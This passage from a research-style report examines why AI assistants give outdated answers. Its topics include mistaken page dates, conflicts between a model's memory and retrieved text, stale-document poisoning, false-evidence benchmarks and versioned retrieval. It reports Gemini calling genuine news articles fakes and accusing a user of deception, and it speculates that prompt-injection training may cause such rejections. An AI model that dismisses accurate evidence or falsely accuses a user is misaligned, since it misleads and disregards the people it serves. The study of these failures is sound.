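All of these methods also depend on accurate dates. A web page can have a publication date, a date of last change, the date the crawler stored it and other dates in its text. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor. Correcting a typo in an old list of candidates can reset its "last updated" date and make the list look new. Republishing an old article has the same effect. If a system uses the date it stored a page, an unchanged page from 2022 will look new when the crawler first finds it.

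Missing dates cause the opposite problem, because a system may treat an undated page as old. In part of their test, Agarwal and colleagues assigned undated passages the date 1 January 1970. A system that combined this default with a recency prior would rank an undated official list as if it were more than 50 years old. Re3 instead learns how to treat missing dates. When Cao and colleagues turned this feature off, the share of questions for which the newest version came first fell from 65 to 41 per cent. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that a re-ranker that favoured recent documents reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing and could promote outdated text when they were wrong.

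Election offices can make their pages easier to rank by stating in the text the year of the election and the full date of the last real change. Software can read such dates well. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the part of Re3 that extracts them was exactly right for at least 95 per cent of the texts. A phrase such as "this year's candidates" contains no date to extract.

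## When the model's memory overrides the retrieved text

An assistant can give an outdated answer even when the top search result states the right one. Some of the outdated answers in the EBU's audit, such as Copilot's about Pope Francis, contained or cited the newer information. The outdated information probably came from the model's parametric memory, although an old page among the search results could also have been the source. Researchers can tell these causes apart only in controlled tests, where they know what the model has memorized and choose the text it receives.

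### From swapped names to real documents

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts between a passage and a model's memory by swapping names. They took questions that the model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind. In a passage about the First World War, for example, they changed the country on which the United States declared war from Germany to Taiwan. When asked whom the United States fought, a model that followed the passage would answer Taiwan, and one that relied on memory would answer Germany.

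When the retrieved text gave a substitute answer, models trained on Google queries with answers from Wikipedia kept the original up to 20 per cent of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75 per cent of the time. Among one model's answers that gave either the original or the substitute, 29.5 per cent gave the original for questions it had trained on, compared with 1.5 per cent when the answer had not appeared in its training questions.

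The design is weak because the altered passages are false, so a model that answers "Germany" has ignored the text but is right about the war. An assistant with an outdated memory, by contrast, gives a wrong answer when it ignores accurate text.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what models do when their memory conflicts with a document. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document. Some documents were correct, while in others the researchers had changed the answer by varying amounts, for instance multiplying a dose by between 0.1 and 10. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer in 4 to 7 per cent of cases. They were far more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in the document.

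The study also measured two factors that affect whether a model keeps its answer. The first is confidence, meaning the probability the model gave to the words of its answer before it saw the document. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The second is how far the document departs from the model's original answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 but kept 20 when they gave 3 or 300. It also kept 20 when the document gave 12, even though 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, so the pattern holds only on average.

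In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used genuine passages instead of altered ones. They collected questions that a model got wrong from memory, then gave it a passage with the right answer. The main models they tested kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models changed to a different wrong answer about ten times as often, so misreading was a much bigger problem than memory.

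The exceptions were more common when the passage also mentioned the remembered answer, which raised the failure rate by 1 to 11 percentage points. For example, a model asked who headlined that year's Super Bowl halftime show answered Beyoncé from memory. It kept that answer after being given a passage that said Coldplay had headlined but mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues then added the remembered answer to other prompts under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, this raised Llama 2 7B's failure rate from 1.4 to 12.5 per cent. Any plausible name placed next to a question might distract a small model, so memory may not account for the whole increase.

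This matters for status facts because news about a change usually mentions what came before. A report that Friedrich Merz has become chancellor will probably name Olaf Scholz, and an obituary of Pope Francis may mention him twenty times and his successor once.

The low failure rates may also understate the problem for status facts. A wrong answer from memory is often a guess, which retrieved text easily overrides. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered only 9 per cent of the news questions correctly from memory, with low confidence, and 97 per cent when given the right article. Those questions asked for details such as the number of points a basketball player had scored in a final, for which the model had no earlier answer. "Who is the German chancellor?" is different, because a model trained in 2024 has read the old answer thousands of times, and that answer was correct at the time.

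### Newer models

Later tests show no simple trend. Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models released in 2024, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on questions about medicine, law, software and platform policies. They gave the models documents supporting the current answer and report that the models followed the documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, some of them much newer, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because they remember more. The smaller models in one family couldn't say who wrote any of the books in the test, so they had no remembered answer to conflict with the text. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant had inconsistent effects. It reduced reliance on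 memory by about 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 models and raised it by about 21 points in one version of Ministral 3.

Prompt wording mattered more than either. For Qwen3-14B, changing only how the prompt asked for the answer moved the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points. A single false sentence about Poland also doesn't represent a web page well. Replacing it with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim led every model to follow the text more often, with a median rise of 19 points. Retrieved news articles are normally coherent, so models should follow them more often than these bare sentences. But a test with one template can't establish whether a model is generally "stubborn" or "open to correction".

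### A comparison of odds

The effects of confidence and plausibility fit a standard rule for weighing evidence:

odds after reading = odds from memory × weight of the page

The weight is how many times more likely this text would be to appear on the page if the new statement were true than if the old one were still true. Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it shows how the two factors combine.

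Suppose a model, from memory, assigns a 98 per cent chance that Scholz is chancellor and a 2 per cent chance that Merz is, or odds of 49 to 1 for Scholz. The model then reads a page that names Merz as chancellor. If such a page is 200 times as likely if Merz is chancellor as if Scholz is, the odds become 200 to 49, or about 4 to 1, for Merz. The table shows how these odds change when the model is more confident in its memory or the page looks less trustworthy.

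| Situation | Odds for Scholz from memory | Weight of the page | Odds after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, credible page | 49 to 1 | 200 | 4 to 1 for Merz |
| Firmer memory, credible page | 999 to 1 | 200 | 5 to 1 for Scholz |
| Ordinary memory, doubtful page | 49 to 1 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 for Scholz |
| Memory adjusted for its age, doubtful page | 2.6 to 1 | 20 | 8 to 1 for Merz |

The last row uses the earlier estimate that an office that changes hands every four years has a 28 per cent chance of changing hands within 16 months. If Merz is the only likely successor, the odds for Scholz are 72 to 28, or 2.6 to 1, and even a doubtful page is enough to make Merz the more likely answer. Odds of 49 to 1 might have been reasonable when the training data ended, but they are wrong for a question asked 16 months later.

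Adjusting for the age of the model's knowledge helps less with events that follow no schedule. The chance that foreign forces will seize a particular president is tiny in any given year, so even a model given the current date needs strong evidence to accept that it has happened. Several independent reports can provide that evidence, but only if the model doesn't treat them as copies of one rumour.

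### Why true news can look false

News outlets report unusual events, so a model that judges reports by what normally happens may reject true ones. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a language model that labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". According to Republic World, ChatGPT treated reports of Maduro's capture as speculation, which fits the same pattern.

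Dates add to the problem. Without a date in the prompt, a model can only infer the present from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this inference with 18 recurring facts. If a model names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, its answer implies a year between 2018 and 2021. In training text, years after the cutoff appear mainly in forecasts, plans and fiction, so a news report with such a date may resemble fiction more than what the model has learned to treat as news.

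In the best-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, told the model that the date was 17 November 2025. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

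Karpathy then realised he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 found the same news, accepted the date and apologised.

This was only one conversation, and it isn't quite the failure seen in the EBU's audit, because the model hadn't retrieved the text it rejected. It does suggest that a text's source affects how much the model trusts it. Gemini 3 rejected headlines from a user but accepted them from its own search tool. That is sensible up to a point, since users can forge a screenshot more easily than Google's results. But the search may also have returned many more pages than Karpathy had supplied, which could have made the difference.

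Other users have reported similar behaviour. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, in which the model attributed dates in 2025 to a "system clock issue". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, when asked to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, described the text in its reasoning as a "purely fictional scenario". Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) recorded that Google's AI answers in search also denied that it was 2025, and that the company had fixed the problem by 30 May that year. These reports don't show how common the problem is, because people post only the strange answers.

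They also don't show why Gemini appears so often. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether it was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. These attacks often include strange claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to reject such claims might also reject an accurate report that sounds strange. This is only a guess, but researchers with access to the training process could test it.

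### How often deployed assistants do this

The best estimate for commercial products comes from the February 2026 test of six models on same-day BBC news. Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and labelled 123 of them (8.2 per cent) "inference override", meaning that the model had put its own reasoning or earlier beliefs ahead of the evidence it retrieved. Those 123 were about 1 per cent of the 12,600 answers the six models gave.

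Overriding the retrieved text accounted for 21.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8 to 9.7 per cent for the other models. The percentage makes Gemini 3 Pro look worse than it was because it made only about 132 errors in total, so its share comes to roughly 28 answers out of 2,100. GPT-5 made more than twice as many errors, so its smaller share comes to between 18 and 31 answers. Grok 4 is the fairer comparison because it was about as accurate overall as Gemini 3 Pro, but it overrode its evidence in at most about 10 answers.

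The category also covers faulty reasoning as well as remembered facts, and faulty reasoning doesn't involve an outdated belief. The same is true of a related tendency Suzgun and colleagues describe, in which a model converts a figure in an article into a more standard one, such as rounding 35.76 km to 40 km.

On this evidence, memory is unlikely to be the main reason for wrong answers once an assistant has found the right page. The 1 per cent figure may still be too low for status facts, because each question stated the date, which removed the confusion that affected Gemini 3 in Karpathy's conversation, and the right answer was always among five options. The questions also asked about details from that day's news, few of which would have had an older answer in the model's memory.

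Questions about voting rules would be a harder test. A researcher could give each assistant the official page on Minnesota's current witness rule and repeat the question many of them got wrong when ISD asked it. If they answered correctly, the fault in June 2026 probably lay with the search or the choice of pages. If they still gave the old rule, memory would be the most likely cause.

### Inside the model

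A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can see which answer each layer favours by converting its internal state into words. When Fouilhé and colleagues did this for the prompts about capitals, the remembered answer and the one in the text separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, in every family of models tested. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that outdated documents had little effect on the model's preference in early layers and a large effect near the output.

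It is less clear which components determine whether a model follows its memory or the text. Much of the research concerns attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Earlier work found that some heads promoted the remembered answer and others the one in the text, which raised hopes that adjusting a few heads could steer a model. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which heads switched roles when the conflict between memory and text changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to fix the problem reliably.

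Ahmed and colleagues have stronger evidence of cause and effect, though for a narrower question. They gave two large models the same document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was still valid on one date and expired on the other. When they copied the internal state at the date from one prompt into the other, most of the preference for the corresponding answer carried over. Copying the state at a date that hadn't changed had almost no effect. Early in the computation, the effect came mostly from attention, and the attention heads involved also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The models therefore seem to use a general comparison mechanism here rather than one specialized for checking whether facts have expired.

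### Prompting, training and decoding

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to rely on the retrieved text. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to use only the document, with a loose one that allowed it to use its own judgement. Under the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and its use of the document fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. A strict prompt should therefore reduce outdated answers from memory, but it also tells the model to follow bad pages. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, telling models to follow the document roughly doubled the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers.

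Removing the old answer from the retrieved text achieves little. When Kortukov and colleagues masked it, the share of cases where models kept their remembered answer fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy also fell slightly in most cases. Many of the affected answers changed from one wrong answer to another.

Training has produced larger effects. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to a model's training data, increasing its size by a quarter, so that memorised answers no longer always matched the text. On questions the model had trained on, the share of remembered answers, measured against substituted answers as before, fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered news questions from a different dataset rose from 21.4 to 25.8 per cent, but accuracy on the original training questions fell from 70.9 to 64.9 per cent.

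Models also relied more on memory when they had been trained with less relevant passages, presumably because those passages had often been useless. A company could reduce this reliance by training its assistant with better search results. But a model that learns always to trust the text will also trust false text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained a small model on documents about thousands of mostly false facts, after which its internal activations no longer marked new false statements in the prompt as false.

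Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene as it chooses each word. Context-aware decoding, which Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe among earlier methods, compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text and favours whatever the text made more likely. For a choice between two answers, its usual form is

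adjusted odds = (odds with the page)^(1+α) ÷ (odds without the page)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction. In the third row of the table, the odds for Merz are 1 to 49 without the page and 20 to 49 with it. If α is 1, the adjusted odds are about 8 to 1 for Merz, so the correction reverses the answer. In effect, it counts the page's evidence twice. That helps when the page is right and the model is too sure of its memory, but it gives the same boost to a page that is wrong. Newer versions, called AdaCAD and CoCoA, vary the strength from word to word. AdaCAD does this according to how far the two sets of predictions differ, while CoCoA also considers how confident the model is.

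Wu and colleagues tried a method that can make a model rely more on its memory. It compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and keeps whichever ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer, on the study's summary measure, rose from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. The method did well overall because the test contained unusually many false documents. In an assistant with good search results and an old memory, it would probably make outdated answers more common, because a model can be very confident of something that is no longer true.

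Context-aware decoding also treats everything the search returned as a single text. If one page names Scholz and another names Merz, giving that text more influence doesn't determine which name the model should use. Li and colleagues' own method compares the documents, favouring those that seem to contain an answer and lead to confident predictions. It gave the best results in 28 of 30 settings. The largest gains were on questions about invented company facts, where the model had no memory to draw on and the documents disagreed.

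## When an outdated document is taken as current

Language models usually follow the text they retrieve, so memory seldom overrides an up-to-date page. But when the page is outdated, following it can lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would have answered correctly from memory, or to overlook a newer page that the search also returned. Researchers have tested these two situations separately, with very different results.

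### A single outdated document

Ahmed and colleagues call the first failure stale-document poisoning. They collected 317 reversals (questions whose official answer has changed): 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

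Each model first answered the questions without any document. The researchers then gave it one document supporting the old answer. They defined the poisoning rate as

P = (right without a document, but not right with the outdated one) ÷ (right without a document)

This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the rate measures only the damage the document does.

In the neutral version, the document was a single line giving its year and the old recommendation. With that line in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 30 per cent of the medical questions it had answered correctly unaided, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 37 per cent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. In each model, adding this instruction changed 19 more answers from right to wrong and none from wrong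 to right.

Labelling the document "most current" had a less consistent effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37 to 61 per cent but barely changed Llama's. With the instruction, the label made no detectable difference to either model's rate.

The main tests used the instruction to follow the document. Poisoning rates varied widely by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
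|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting outdated documents, and in medicine they did worse. GPT-5.5 was also misled, even though it answered 92 to 100 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, depending on the subject. After reading an outdated one, it no longer answered correctly 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously got right, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The prompt probably included the instruction, so these figures may not apply to neutral wording.

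The models nearly always followed up-to-date documents too. In medicine, Ahmed and colleagues found that such documents never led six open models to change a right answer to a wrong one. The models could use documents well but didn't reliably distinguish current ones from outdated ones.

The previous section's rule for weighing evidence shows why an old page should have little influence. Suppose doctors recommended drug A in 2015 and have recommended drug B since 2023. A 2015 page recommending A would exist whether or not the advice later changed, so its weight as evidence about today's advice is close to 1. A model that has learned of the change should still answer B. A 2026 page recommending A would be much stronger evidence, because it would be unlikely to exist if B were still the standard treatment.

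### Changing only the date of the question

To test whether models take account of a document's age, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old answer stopped applying. They gave each model the same document and question twice, once with a date when the document was still valid and once with a date after its replacement. The score was the share of old answers on the first date minus the share on the second. A model that always gave the old answer would score 0, and one that switched every time would score 1.

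In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases with dates alone and in all 50 with a stated end date.

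The low scores in the first column are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Those prompts didn't show when the advice had changed, so a model could switch reliably only if it had already learned of the change and roughly when it happened. The test can't show whether the models lacked this information or failed to use it. The perfect scores come from a task that requires little more than comparing two dates. Still, the experiment shows that large models can make very good use of the date of a change, which web pages seldom provide.

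The experiment described earlier, in which the researchers copied a model's internal state from one prompt to another, also suggests that large models can use such information. It tested each model on only 20 questions, all ones where the model already switched as it should. It therefore shows how the comparison affects an answer, but not how often models make that comparison in ordinary use.

A model can recognise that a document may be old and still give a wrong answer when told to follow it. In another test, the smaller models labelled each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, along with 39 of the 87 up-to-date ones. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. When a separate prompt told them to follow the same documents, Llama still lost 35 of 53 right answers on documents it had labelled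 superseded, and Qwen lost 36 of 49 on those it had labelled uncertain. A system that asks a model to check its sources would therefore need to act on the result, for example by removing the suspect document before the model answers.

### An old passage beside a current one

A search usually returns several pages, which may include both current and outdated ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this mix, using questions based on changes to Wikipedia. They compared its monthly copies from June to November 2024, used software to find sentences whose facts had changed, and had language models write questions about them. This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current passage and at least one outdated passage. They tested models on 10,000 of these questions.

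The prompt included the current date and each passage's last-modified date, and instructed the model to prioritize the most current information. The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set contained the current passage and two that didn't answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of those two.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
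|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave no definite answer. One outdated passage therefore lowered their accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, even though the passages included the right answer and were all dated.

The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only an outdated passage than when it found neither the outdated nor the current version. With neither version, they more often answered "I don't know," whereas an outdated passage gave them a specific answer to repeat.

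The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When the prompt contained only the current passage and the outdated one, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 per cent of the time with the current passage first and 75 per cent with it last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the current passage last, when it was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent with it first. A company that changes the model behind its assistant may therefore need to test the order again.

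The old passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were unusually similar to the current ones, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. On the open web, an outdated page is more likely to come from a different author and to cover the subject differently. This could make the conflict easier to notice or make the old page look like an independent source.

### Why choosing the newest page is not enough

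*HoH* and LongSeal, a similar benchmark, are the two tests mentioned earlier that a program could pass by choosing the newest document, because nearly all the misleading documents are older. The models in *HoH* clearly didn't do this reliably, even though they had the dates and were told to use them. But if a newer model scored well, researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed the evidence or only sorted it by date.

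Hu and colleagues built a harder test, TREKBench-Ctrl, from 144 questions about facts that change quickly. Each model received a fixed set of documents that included some known to contain the right answer and up to 20 distractors that supported wrong answers. One example is about the record for Album of the Year awards. An outdated page from before February 2024 lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins each. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, but it covers only artists. Each page is accurate for its own date and scope, but neither answers the question.

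The researchers also created false evidence by putting recent dates on outdated pages, as a website might when it republishes old news, and by changing details in accurate pages to support an invented answer. In the example, the invented answer was that John Hanes had six wins. In one version of the test, these pages had suspicious web addresses such as totally-real-news.info. In another, the researchers hid all the documents' addresses.

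GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that the company has since succeeded, produced these results. The counts follow from the percentages.

| Documents given to the model | Right answers out of 144 | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold documents only | 102 | 70.8% | – |
| With outdated pages | 93 | 64.6% | 6.3 |
| With outdated pages and pages answering a different question | 80 | 55.6% | 15.3 |
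| With false evidence as well, addresses visible | 62 | 43.1% | 27.8 |
| With false evidence as well, addresses hidden | 49 | 34.0% | 36.8 |

Each version had a similar total number of distractors, so their type seems to have caused most of the difference. In a separate check on 64 questions, accuracy was 62.5 per cent with five outdated pages and 57.8 per cent with 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

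Mixing in pages that answered a different question raised Qwen3.8 27B's loss from 6.3 points with outdated pages to 8.3, a smaller increase than the 9 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Qwen3.8 27B lost 35.4 points with false evidence and hidden addresses. The test has few questions, so the exact size of each increase is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 9-point increase runs from about 1 to 17.

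The largest loss also calls for some caution. With the addresses hidden, a model can reject a convincing invention only by checking it against other documents, and for some questions those documents may not contain enough evidence. Two people checked 30 questions and could always identify the right answer, but Hu and colleagues can't rule out that some of the other questions have no clear answer.

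They also tested how much models depend on a page's date and web address. In the version with only outdated distractors, swapping dates between those pages and the gold documents without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping web addresses between false pages and gold documents lowered it by 23.6 points. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on these labels rather than on the content. That seems too strong for dates. A careful reader would also use the date, and a 7.3-point loss is fairly small when the swap makes the old page look newer. The models may have found other clues in the text. The result for web addresses is more worrying because anyone can register a respectable-looking address.

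Asking the model to select trustworthy, up-to-date documents before answering helped against false evidence, raising GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent when addresses were visible. It did not help when the only distractors were outdated documents, which is the problem with most old election pages. In that case, accuracy fell from 64.6 to 62.5 per cent.

### Why one old page can do more harm than twenty

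Up to 20 outdated pages reduced GPT-5.4-mini's correct answers by only about 9 per cent, from 102 to 93. In the poisoning test, a single outdated line reduced the models' correct answers by 17 to 91 per cent when they were prompted to follow it. The tests differed in several ways, so these results don't contradict each other.

The most important difference is probably that the documents in the second test also included the right answer. In the poisoning test, the text contained only the old answer, so the model could produce the new one only from memory. A current page provides evidence against the old one, and its date usually shows which is newer.

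The prompts also steered the models in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues warned the model that the documents would conflict and asked for the latest value that still held in the relevant year. The strongest prompt in the poisoning test instructed the model to follow the document even if it contradicted the model's prior knowledge. With neutral wording, the smaller models lost 30 and 37 per cent of their medical answers, still far more than 9 per cent.

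The measures also differ, because the poisoning rate counts only answers that change from right to wrong. The fall from 102 to 93 is a net figure, so answers that changed from wrong to right may have offset some of the errors.

Model progress doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4-mini and still lost 89 per cent of its medical answers when given one old document. Progress may, however, explain why models from 2024 lost 12 to 23 points in *HoH* with a current passage present, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 6.3 in the later test. The two tests used different questions and documents, so this comparison is only suggestive.

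A direct test would be to ask the same models the same questions with the old document alone, the new one alone and both together. The 317 reversals would suit this test well because each question already has a matched pair of documents. Until someone runs it, the evidence suggests that an assistant is most at risk of giving an outdated answer when every page it retrieves is old. For a question about Minnesota's witness rule, adding one page with the current rule would probably help more than removing two of five outdated pages.

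### Publication dates and periods of validity

Re-ranking by date can help get that current page to the model, but in the re-ranking test by Ahmed and colleagues described earlier, poisoning rates remained between 53 and 61 per cent even with accurate dates. In an earlier, idealised test, choosing the newest document reduced poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model. The researchers don't treat that result as a realistic estimate.

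A publication date isn't enough to tell whether software documentation is current, because developers maintain several versions at once. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. Someone using 3.8.10 who received the newest page could get instructions for an older version.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels every passage with its document and version, works out which version a question concerns, and searches only that one. The paper tests it on 869 questions about software and 547 about five amended UK laws. Depending on the language model, ordinary retrieval answered 34 to 58 per cent of the software questions correctly, and the full system 84 to 94 per cent. On the law questions, ordinary retrieval scored 21 to 26 per cent and the full system 68 to 75 per cent.

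Much of the benefit came from filtering by document and version. With GPT-5.4-mini, this filter alone reached 85.5 per cent on the software questions, about the same as a more elaborate system that stored the versions as a graph. The full system reached 94.4 per cent because it also compared each version with the next and stored the differences, which can be used to answer questions that no single page answers. For example, the Python 3.13 documentation may describe a feature without marking it as new, and only a comparison with version 3.12 shows when it was added.

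Incomplete archives made the system less precise but not much less reliable. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26 per cent of the versions, it identified the exact version in which a change occurred for 20 per cent of the questions tested, down from 82 per cent. But it still identified the right pair of remaining versions, one before the change and one after, 85 per cent of the time. An assistant with a few archived copies of an election page could show that a rule changed between two dates, even if it couldn't determine the exact day.

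### Recording what replaced what

Most web pages don't have version numbers, so a system has to work out when one statement replaces another. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a way to do this in MemStrata, a memory product for AI agents. Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata.

The software breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as a program, its time limit and 1,800 seconds. If a later statement gives a different value for the same subject and relation, the software marks the old statement as no longer applicable and records what replaced it. It keeps the old statement but no longer returns it in ordinary searches.

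Similarity scores can't distinguish statements that contradict each other from statements that repeat the same fact. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity was 0.81 for contradictory statements and 0.80 for repeated facts.

In four tests on software facts, ordinary retrieval gave the replaced value for 15 to 40 per cent of questions when the model had to answer. With the supersession records, the rate was 0 to 3 per cent. The comparison favours the product because the ordinary system received both values without dates or any other sign of which was newer. The tests show that removing an old value works when the software has identified it correctly, but they do not show how much better the product would be than a system that uses dates. Each test had only 20 to 30 questions, and all used the same small model.

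The sentences also followed simple templates, on which the software identified the replacement correctly about 97 per cent of the time. On messier text, its success at extracting the facts fell to about 44 per cent. Yadav acknowledges that extraction limits the method.

In an earlier test, outdated statements carried the label "[OUTDATED]", and removing it reduced a standard system's accuracy by 14 points. Yadav treats the label as a flaw in that test because it gave the answer away, but for the same reason, a similar label may be useful to anyone who keeps old pages online.

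Another system, *post-graph-rag* (2026), records a validity interval only when the text states one. It discards vague expressions such as "later", since a wrong date could be worse than none, and treats an undated fact as valid at all times. Few texts give the necessary dates, so the system mostly relies on the order of the documents. Its operator supplies the documents in order and specifies which relations can't hold at the same time. When two statements conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This suits annual company reports, but nobody supplies a reliable order for the open web, so an old article republished today could replace a correct statement.

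These methods work well for Minnesota's witness rule because the new rule completely replaced the old one. For a temporary rule, such as Arizona's signature deadline, the system also needs the rule's end date.

Candidate lists are harder because a second candidate for governor doesn't replace the first. The software must allow many names at once and remove one only if that person withdraws or is disqualified. A statement that no candidates have been announced is harder still. It doesn't share a subject and relation with the news that a particular person is running, so the simple rule would keep both statements. To remove the first, the system would need a separate rule that one declared candidate makes it false.

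## Why assistants deny that something has happened

An assistant can write "no candidates have been named" without having read it anywhere. It can make that claim simply because it found no names, whereas naming the wrong chancellor requires a name from an old page or its training data. Checking the links often doesn't help, because the linked pages may not mention any candidates, which seems to confirm the answer.

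A false denial usually happens in one of two ways. The assistant may repeat a page that correctly reported, weeks or months ago, that nobody had made an announcement. Or it may search, find no announcement and conclude that there hasn't been one. A model answering from memory can make the same mistake by assuming that an event it has no record of never happened, which is probably why ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

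If a cited page contains the denial, the assistant probably copied it, and better handling of dates would help. If no cited page does, the model probably drew the conclusion itself, and the fix is to change how it interprets a search that finds nothing and what it writes afterwards.

### How fast a denial expires

Suppose candidates for governor announce at random, one every 30 days on average (an invented rate, for illustration). Under the exponential model of change, a page that correctly reported "none yet" t days ago is still right with probability e^(−t/30), which is about 50 per cent after 21 days and about 14 per cent after 60.

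The exponent is the expected number of announcements since the date of the page, so the denial goes out of date faster once filing opens. If filing opened 20 days ago, and announcements have since come every five days instead of every 30, the expected number for the 60-day-old page is 40/30 + 20/5, or about 5.3. The chance that the page is still right falls to about 0.5 per cent.

A denial about a whole group is especially likely to become outdated because any member can make it false. Suppose that the 30-day average comes from ten possible candidates, each of whom would take 300 days on average to announce. After 60 days, a statement that one particular person has not declared still holds with probability e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the statement that nobody has. Once someone declares, the broader denial stays false for that election, even if the candidate later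 withdraws.

Real announcements tend to cluster. An incumbent's retirement may bring three candidates in a week, after months with none. At the same average rate, clustering makes long quiet periods more likely, so a denial may stay true for longer than the formula suggests. But retirements and filing dates are public, and an assistant that knows of one should trust an older denial much less.

### When a failed search is evidence

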